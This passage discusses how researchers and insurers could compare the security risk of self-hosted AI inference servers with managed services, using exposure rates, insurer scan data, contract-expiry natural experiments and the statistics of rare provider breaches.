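Exposures are more common than incidents, so a study can compare exposure rates using far fewer deployments. About 200 servers in each group would be enough to detect a difference if 10% of one group and 20% of the other were running software with a serious known flaw. The health service could have that answer within months, though it would still have to estimate how often such flaws lead to harm.

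Insurers could do a cheaper study now. At-Bay already combines incident reports with pre-incident scans of customers' systems. It could add a few questions to its application form: how many models the business runs, who operates each inference server, whether outsiders can reach it and what data it handles. It could then compare businesses of similar size, industry and security staffing, though they would still differ in ways At-Bay hadn't asked about.

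A forced change would help with those. If a vendor stopped selling the on-premises version of its model, customers would have to switch when their contracts ran out. Customers whose contracts ended this year would probably be similar to those with two years left, so a researcher could compare the two groups almost as if they had been assigned at random. Coalition and At-Bay may already be able to try this with email, because Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2016 and 2019 in October 2025.

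Rare failures at providers would be the hardest part to measure. If each provider has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, a two-year trial with one provider has a 90% chance of seeing none, however many clinics take part. Such a trial would probably make the managed service look safer than it is. With ten providers, the chance of seeing none is still about 36%. Following 20 providers for five years should yield about five breaches. That is enough to give a rough idea of how many customers a breach usually affects, but not of how bad the worst could be.
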